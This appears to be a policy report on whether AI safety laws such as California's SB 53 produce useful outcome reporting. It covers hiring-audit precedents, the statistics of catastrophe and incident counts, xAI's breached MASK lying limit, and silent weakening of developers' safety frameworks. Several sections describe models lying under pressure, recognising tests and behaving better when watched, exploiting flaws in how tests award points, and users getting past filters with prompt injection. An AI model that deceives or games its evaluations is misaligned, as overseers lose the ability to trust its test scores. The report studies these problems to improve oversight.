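The closest AI precedent for required outcome reporting is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools. The published results are numerical, which SB 53 does not require.

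The main number is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rule-of-thumb sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply with it.

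The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software could therefore reach different answers about whether they need an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives it.

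In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law, since some may have used no such tools or sent their notices by email. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up question, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is complying.

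Publishing a bad result could also cost more than withholding it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors in those interviews thought that many tools on the market fell below that level.

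*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, running to November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits at least one ratio was below 0.8, so employers did publish some unwelcome numbers. But the audits were often poor. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, sometimes for more applicants than the audit counted. The law lets auditors use invented test data when real data are scarce, and at least one auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which can't show whether the real tool is biased. Employers may also pool data with other users of the same software, so an employer's audit might contain few of its own applicants.

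New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an audit of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The city also relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

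SB 53 leaves less room for opting out, because computing power and revenue determine which developers it covers. But developers still make the first judgement about individual events. If a model deceives its developer, the company must decide whether this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk to know whether it has to report it. If California receives no incident reports from a developer, officials won't know whether nothing happened or the company decided it didn't have to report what happened.

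## Can the outcomes of frontier AI be measured well enough to report?

Some outcomes of frontier AI can be measured well enough to report. Catastrophes are so rare that a clean record proves very little, and counts of smaller incidents depend on how hard a company looks for them. Test results are quicker to get and more informative. But once a company has promised not to release a model above a certain score, it can keep the score down in several ways that make the model no safer.

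### A clean record on catastrophes

Suppose one developer's models have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's have a 0.1 per cent chance. The first developer is ten times as dangerous, yet it has a 90.4 per cent chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.0 per cent for the rival. If someone initially thought a developer was equally likely to be either kind, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their estimate of the chance that it is the more dangerous kind only from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent.

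A catastrophe in those ten years would be far better evidence. It would shift the odds to about 91:9 that the developer was the dangerous kind, but only after people had died.

Pooling the records of several companies helps a little. If five similar developers all had clean records for ten years, the odds would move to about 39:61. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent, a regulator would need about 3,000 clean developer-years, or 300 years of data from ten companies. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the risk stays the same while companies replace their models every few months.

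### Counting smaller incidents

Smaller incidents, such as a user getting past a safeguard or a model trying to switch off its monitor, should happen often enough for developers to count them. But a developer can only report the incidents it notices. If two developers each have 100 incidents in a year, and one detects 80 of them while the other detects 40, the one with worse monitoring will report half as many and look safer.

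The same problem can make a company's record look worse when its safety improves. Suppose the second developer doubles its detection rate to 80 per cent and cuts its actual incidents from 100 to 75. It would then report 60 incidents instead of 40, an increase of 50 per cent.

Detection rates could easily differ this much between companies. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, lists its detection sources in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*: internal testing, automated monitoring, employees, users, and public comments on the social network X. A company can expand or neglect any of these without changing its models. Outsiders can't make up for a company's weak detection, because most people use AI in private. xAI (2025) made this point in its *Risk Management Framework*, contrasting chatbots with social media, where users can report the abuse they see.

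A second, independent search can give a rough detection rate. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 incidents, and outside reviewers searching the same records find 30, including 12 of the same ones. The monitors caught 40 per cent of the incidents the reviewers found, so the real total is probably around 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method undercounts incidents that are hard for anyone to see, such as those a model hid well, because both searches would miss them.

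Developers could let outsiders test their monitoring systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The exercise didn't produce a detection rate, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to estimate how many incidents they are likely to have missed.

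### What a test can measure

Filters are among the easier things to test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that its filter missed 3 per cent of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20 per cent when testers added prompt injection, which is text written to trick the system into ignoring its instructions. For restricted chemical knowledge, it missed 0 per cent without prompt injection and 12 per cent with it.

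The filter stops nearly everyone who asks directly but misses one request in five from people who know a common trick. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, someone who tried five times would have a 67 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

Even so, readers can't easily tell whether the result met xAI's own standard. The company's framework allowed a release only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. A post on the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, notes that xAI didn't specify whether this limit applied to requests that use tricks. The model may also refuse some requests that the filter lets through, so the filter's 20 per cent miss rate doesn't show whether the model met the limit.

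Companies also make mistakes in their tests. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI realised that earlier cards had reported refusal results for English prompts only, although the test set covered six languages. In August 2026 it corrected several results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing them. Such corrections are a good sign, and they are possible only when a company publishes figures that can be wrong.

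### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 xAI became one of the few developers to publish a numerical limit on a test result and promise to release only models that scored below it. The test was MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers ask the same thing again without the pressure and compare the answers. The score is the share of questions on which the model contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe, and xAI set its limit at 50 per cent.

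| Date | Model or document | MASK lying rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Risk framework | Limit: below 50% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% |
| 30 December 2025 | Framework for SB 53 | Limit: below 50% |
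| 30 June 2026 | New framework | No figure for loss of control |
| 2026 | Grok 4.5, on a regraded test | 0.67% |

xAI broke its limit within a week. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) puts the high score down partly to safety training that teaches the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent. It adds that xAI built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

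This explanation is weak. The limit made no exception for coding models, as the AI Lab Watch post pointed out. The card also gives people's ability to use the model for general chat as the reason for running the test. And a coding agent that lies about its own work could be more dangerous than a chatbot that lies in general conversation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater for models that act on their own.

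xAI's breach of its safety policy became news in the week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told The Information that the company was trying to violate its policy "quietly" (*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, 2025). But he could find the violation because xAI had published the numerical result of its honesty test. If xAI had reported only that it tested the model for honesty and judged the risk acceptable, nobody outside the company would have known about the violation.

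The next model could run with or without reasoning, and it exceeded the limit when run without. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a short instruction to answer truthfully cut the lying rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 per cent without reasoning. xAI left the instruction out of the version it released and recommended that customers add it themselves if truthfulness mattered to them.

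Grok 4.1 narrowly passed in both modes, but it lied more often than the older Grok 4, which had scored 43 per cent. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score by about 3 points either way, so 49 per cent is hard to tell apart from 51. A company could also easily get a narrow pass by testing repeatedly. A model with a true rate of 51 per cent would pass a fresh set of 1,000 questions about 26 per cent of the time. If a company tested five such versions, each on fresh questions, at least one would pass about 78 per cent of the time. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but a reader who sees only one score can't rule it out.

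xAI's framework for California's law kept the limit two days before SB 53 came into force. From then on, another release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have been illegal. Six months later a new framework replaced it, and its passage on loss of control refers to "a set of benchmarks" without naming any or giving a number. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67 per cent and calls it a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

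Most of the fall to 0.67 per cent may have come from xAI's decision to stop counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. The change is sensible, since playing a role isn't lying, but it means the new score can't be compared with the old ones. xAI could have solved this by grading one model both ways and publishing both results.

The AI Lab Watch post makes the more basic objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophe. MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, while the serious danger is a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well until someone releases it. The pass mark was also easier to meet than it looked, because the score counts only outright lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63 per cent of the questions, was honest on 14 per cent, and dodged or had no clear belief on the rest. A model could get its lying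 score under 50 per cent by dodging more often. As with Medicare's hospital scores, a good MASK result means less once companies start aiming for it.

So publishing the score exposed a broken promise, but the limit itself probably did little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### The dispute over perplexity

Most tests of ability stop being useful as models improve. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4.1 scored 61 per cent and human experts scored 22 per cent, so a regulator would learn little from a higher score on the next model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that he expects to remain useful. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has never seen.

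OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. At a score of 0.76, the equivalent is 2.1 options. Over this small drop, models went from holding fluent conversations to solving open problems in mathematics, which began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

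He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better than they can now. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not propose a first limit or a date. He conceded that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach it to reason and complete tasks.

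Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this gap his main objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called OpenAI's disclosure valuable, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the comparison he drew between OpenAI's models, using a broad index of what finished models can do:

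| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to stop at 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the same problem over a longer period. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 came out almost three years earlier.

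Kaplan also thinks a limit would change what companies do, possibly for the worse. A developer that can't improve its pretraining will rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to get high scores without doing the task. He would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

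Kaplan has the better argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so they disagree less than it seems. Comparing companies is also difficult because OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal code, which rivals don't have. Microsoft's head of AI objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. An independent body could test every company's models on the same secret text, although differences in how models split text into pieces would still complicate the comparison.

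Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law. One model above the threshold is enough to bring a company under the law, but computing power is becoming a poor guide to which models are the most capable. Perplexity would at least reflect improvements in how efficiently companies use computing power.

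Neither measure tells anyone whether a model is safe. At best, they tell a regulator when a company needs stronger safeguards.

### The pressure to find nothing

A company has a reason not to find an ability in its model if finding it would trigger an expensive response. Anthropic's safety policy, which Holden Karnofsky helped design, originally committed the company to pause if a model reached certain abilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Explaining why Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026, Karnofsky wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. A pause would have been commercially devastating while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

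A company can give in to such pressure without faking anything, because it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and each week of testing has a 20 per cent chance of revealing this.

| Weeks of testing | Chance that testers miss the ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |

A company that tests a model for one week and a company that tests for ten can both truthfully report that they found no dangerous ability, but only the second has learned much. Every week of testing costs money and raises the chance of bad news, so even honest managers will find good reasons to stop. A test result is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader also has two facts about process: how long the testing lasted and who decided that was enough.

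Removing the consequence of a positive finding would remove the pressure to avoid one, but then a company could find a dangerous ability and release the model anyway. A milder consequence might work better. If a positive finding meant turning on a filter instead of stopping all releases, the company would have less to lose from testing thoroughly.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a water supply, a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. xAI acknowledged this problem in the same framework that set its MASK limit. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as their perplexity falls.

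Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it does not detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects half of its tests, its developer will measure a rate of 5 per cent. If the next model detects 95 per cent of its tests, the developer will measure 0.5 per cent and report a tenfold improvement, although the rate of misbehaviour with real users has not changed.

Some encouraging results from 2026 are hard to interpret because, as Kaplan warned, models are increasingly aware of being tested. Anthropic's larger models did better on its automated measure of misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how the models they use internally score on tests of this awareness, which could help readers judge how far to trust the other scores. The problem is smaller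 for filters, which are simpler programs that only sort requests.

Models can also cheat on a test by exploiting flaws in how it awards points. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models did this across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and runs them on many companies' models, so readers can compare developers. But it will have to keep changing the scenarios, or developers will start training their models to pass them.

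## Did developers' safety documents change once reporting became compulsory?

Developers' safety documents changed a great deal once reporting became compulsory. Around the time SB 53 took effect, the leading companies published new documents and lengthened old ones. Over the same months, several also weakened their most demanding promises, often without telling readers what had changed. The laws certainly caused some of the new documents, but it is much harder to show that they caused anything else.

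### Before compulsory reporting

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including promises to attack their own models to find weaknesses and to protect their model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that they had kept their promises. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

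Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but did not disclose it could still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The study therefore shows fairly well how much companies disclosed when no law required it, but little about how they behaved.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. Their 65 criteria came largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. Much of the shortfall had nothing to do with the difficulty of the science, since a company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54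 per cent.

Low scores are unsurprising for a young industry judged by criteria designed for older ones. The researchers checked whether companies had written down commitments, not whether they kept them. For SB 53, the wording matters more than the scores, because the act requires companies to follow what they wrote. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept.

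Voluntary disclosure may also have been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 scores helped make the case for SB 53, came out again in 2025, and according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), it shows transparency declining after an early improvement.

### New documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It already had a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published in 2023 and revised several times, but it wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said it would use the new framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while the older policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes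 beyond the law or differs from it.

This arrangement lets Anthropic publish ambitious goals without legal risk, but it also limits what the law can enforce. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, that would not count as breaking its framework under SB 53, although a false statement about what it had done could still be illegal.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, calls the result a "dual-track system". She says the detailed commitments have no legal force, while the legally binding document is thin and vague, defining tiers of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a similar charge in October 2026, adding that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,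 replied that the company needed the flexibility, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy can reach its legally binding compliance framework within about two weeks. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the voluntary policy on 26 May 2026 and revised the same threshold in the compliance framework on 8 June. It changed its threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July and updated the compliance framework to match on 24 July.

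OpenAI published its own compliance document on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new 20-page document covers topics including security, incident response, manipulation of the public and the models OpenAI must report on in Europe.

Much of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would still be hard to violate. OpenAI calls its tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds" but defines them in words, without test scores. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat. OpenAI says it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable. It also says it "may" ask outside experts for input. A developer that wrote this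 about its biological filter could release the model without hiring any biologists and still comply with its framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document, so the safety team is less likely to learn much from writing it.

Other developers revised the frameworks they already had. The dates and changes below come mostly from Zhu, who collected every public version.

| Date | Developer | What changed |
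|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | New compliance framework |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | New framework for SB 53, with few changes from August |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Reviews its framework at least yearly instead of every six months |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause; adds regular risk reports and a roadmap |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | 57 new commitments; high-risk models may come out once safeguards reduce the risk |
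| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Strengthens ten commitments and weakens six |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | New compliance framework |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Drops its numerical limit on lying |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver, a South Korean company | Replaces quarterly evaluations with assessments before and after launch |

Microsoft had voluntarily promised a review every six months, but it reduced this to one a year, the minimum SB 53 requires. In its changelog, Microsoft described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

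### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's promise to pause training or delay releases was the most demanding in any framework, but the company weakened it in October 2024. Under the new version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this weakening in the changelog.

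Some of Anthropic's firm commitments survived until 2026, including a promise to stop training any model as capable as one that needed stricter security until that security was in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, removed them. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one like it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

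This time Anthropic did announce the change, and explained it at length. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the policy centre GovAI thought it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

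In return, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and submits some of them to external review. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on policy changes since the previous report and on the limits of the company's monitoring, and it covers some unreleased models. SB 53 does not require such detailed public reporting. The risk reports and the old commitment cannot really replace each other, because the reports give readers much more information about the danger, while the commitment covered what Anthropic would do about it.

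In December 2025, when Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later the company dropped its best-known commitment. SB 53 did not prevent this because the commitment was part of the company's voluntary policy.

### Changes that developers did not announce

Readers can judge whether a framework has become weaker by comparing the two versions line by line or by relying on the company's own account of what changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how far that account can be trusted. The September 2026 study uses every public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had revised theirs. Zhu tracked 710 commitments, including new ones, across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

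Zhu classified each commitment as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or moved to another document. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who acts, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a bad result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn about the change. A change was announced if the account identified it, partly announced if the account mentioned the general area without saying what happened, and silent if the account left it out.

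Two versions of the "silent revision rate" follow from this:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Here M is the number of material changes, S the number missing from the account and P the number only partly announced in it. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs. Those contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were missing from the accounts and 134 were only partly announced. The strict rate is 252 out of 392, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate is 118 out of 392, or 30 per cent.

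OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened a commitment without mentioning the change in its twelve-item changelog. The company had said that it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to help test its models. The new version replaced this with a clause about outside evaluations at the company's discretion. Google DeepMind only partly disclosed a change that September. One of its danger thresholds had been AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

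| Revision | Date of later version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| *All before SB 53 took effect* | | 153 | 60% | 23% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
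| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| *All after SB 53 took effect* | | 239 | 67% | 35% |

The strict rate was 60 per cent before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. This is weak evidence that the law made things worse, because there are only three revisions on one side and five on the other, and three of the five came from companies with no earlier revision. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on both sides, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell. The figures show no sign of the improvement that SB 53's duty to justify changes might have brought. Zhu gives a convincing explanation, which is that a company can justify a revision without listing what it revised. He therefore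 proposes making developers itemise every change.

#### Were most of the changes for the worse?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share was 78 per cent before SB 53 took effect and 72 per cent after.

The 75 per cent figure makes the changes look worse than they were, because it leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakening makes up about 48 per cent of all material changes. Meta, for example, weakened or removed 11 commitments in April 2026 but added 57. But a count gives every commitment the same weight. Anthropic's version 3.0 added 26 commitments, and 26 new promises about reporting would not make up for losing a promise to stop.

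Companies were also less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, they left 70 per cent of weakened commitments unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. On the lenient reading, which counts a mention of the general area of a change, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments, and he had also written the rules and had a hypothesis to test. An AI system built on Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass through all 710 rows, and other runs of Claude checked its work. The study includes more versions from Anthropic than from any other developer, so Claude was partly assessing its own maker's documents. The results show no obvious favouritism, since 88 per cent of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments were coded as weakening, a higher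 share than for any developer except OpenAI.

The coding is least reliable on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Two other Claude models agreed with Zhu on this less often than the usual standard requires even for tentative conclusions. When he rechecked the disputed rows, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The strict rate also drops to 49 per cent if a whole section of a framework counts as announced whenever the account identifies one change in it. Companies probably fail to spell out between half and two-thirds of what they change.

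### Did anything become clearer?

Anthropic provides the best evidence that revisions can be easy to follow. For five of its revisions, four of them since SB 53 took effect, it published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's accompanying prose left out two. But the company published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Of that version's 86 material changes, 27 went unmentioned even on the lenient reading, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

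The record for Anthropic's compliance framework is less helpful. The company lists what changed in each version, but it has removed the first three versions from the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the list against the original texts.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps each former goal in its original wording, with the date the company set it and what became of it. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that finds ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. That goal concerned a result, and an outsider can see whether Anthropic moved the deadline or changed the test. SB 53 does not require developers to set such goals or keep this kind of record.

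xAI is at the other end. Its June 2026 framework made 44 material changes to the December one, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment. SB 53 requires a justification for such changes, but Zhu searched for any account of the revision and found none. If xAI did publish one, it did not put it where an interested reader would look.

#### Outside grades

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They judged that companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

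| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | Not graded | F |

The other three companies are Chinese, and none did better than a D- for frameworks. Overall grades mostly stayed the same or fell, so fuller documents did not impress the panel much. The panel was not neutral, though. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades also depend mostly on what companies publish, as Wang and colleagues' scores did.

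#### Training-data summaries in Europe

The EU's AI Act is a clearer example of a compulsory document, though it concerns copyright and privacy more than catastrophic risk. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. The Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the Irish research group AIAL published its count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Many providers had submitted their summaries as enforcement approached, so the prospect of fines probably helped.

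AIAL graded 38 of the summaries. Most earned a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The template asks which websites the company collected data from, but no provider named any. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition, so a newspaper could not tell whether its articles were included. Some summaries were hard to find. OpenAI put its own on a general help page, separate from its model documentation. AIAL concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations.

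The law got companies to publish a document that they would hardly have written otherwise, and they filled it in as loosely as they could. Smaller developers seem to have barely noticed the Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than four million documentation pages on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, along with discussions and edit histories, and found only about 1,500 records that mentioned the Act. Most statements about compliance concerned who was responsible and did not explain how anyone complied. Many projects on the site probably have no obligations under the Act, so the low count doesn't prove that developers broke the law.

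### Why the timing does not settle the cause

In a few cases, companies named the law as their reason for a change. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their compliance frameworks for SB 53 and similar laws, Microsoft cited its legal obligations when it made its reviews less frequent, and the European summaries follow a legal template. For the other changes, the only evidence that the law caused them is that they came at about the same time, which is weak evidence for several reasons.

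Developers' existing safety documents partly shaped the laws. CSIS found that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry was already doing. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Developers will therefore already have the documents such a law is based on when it takes effect.

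Developers were also revising their frameworks before they had to. Zhu lists eight revisions in 2025 and ten in the first eight months of 2026, five of them Anthropic's. Most companies had published their first framework only in February 2025, many of them to keep a promise made to governments at the 2024 Seoul summit. A second version a year or so later would have been normal without any law.

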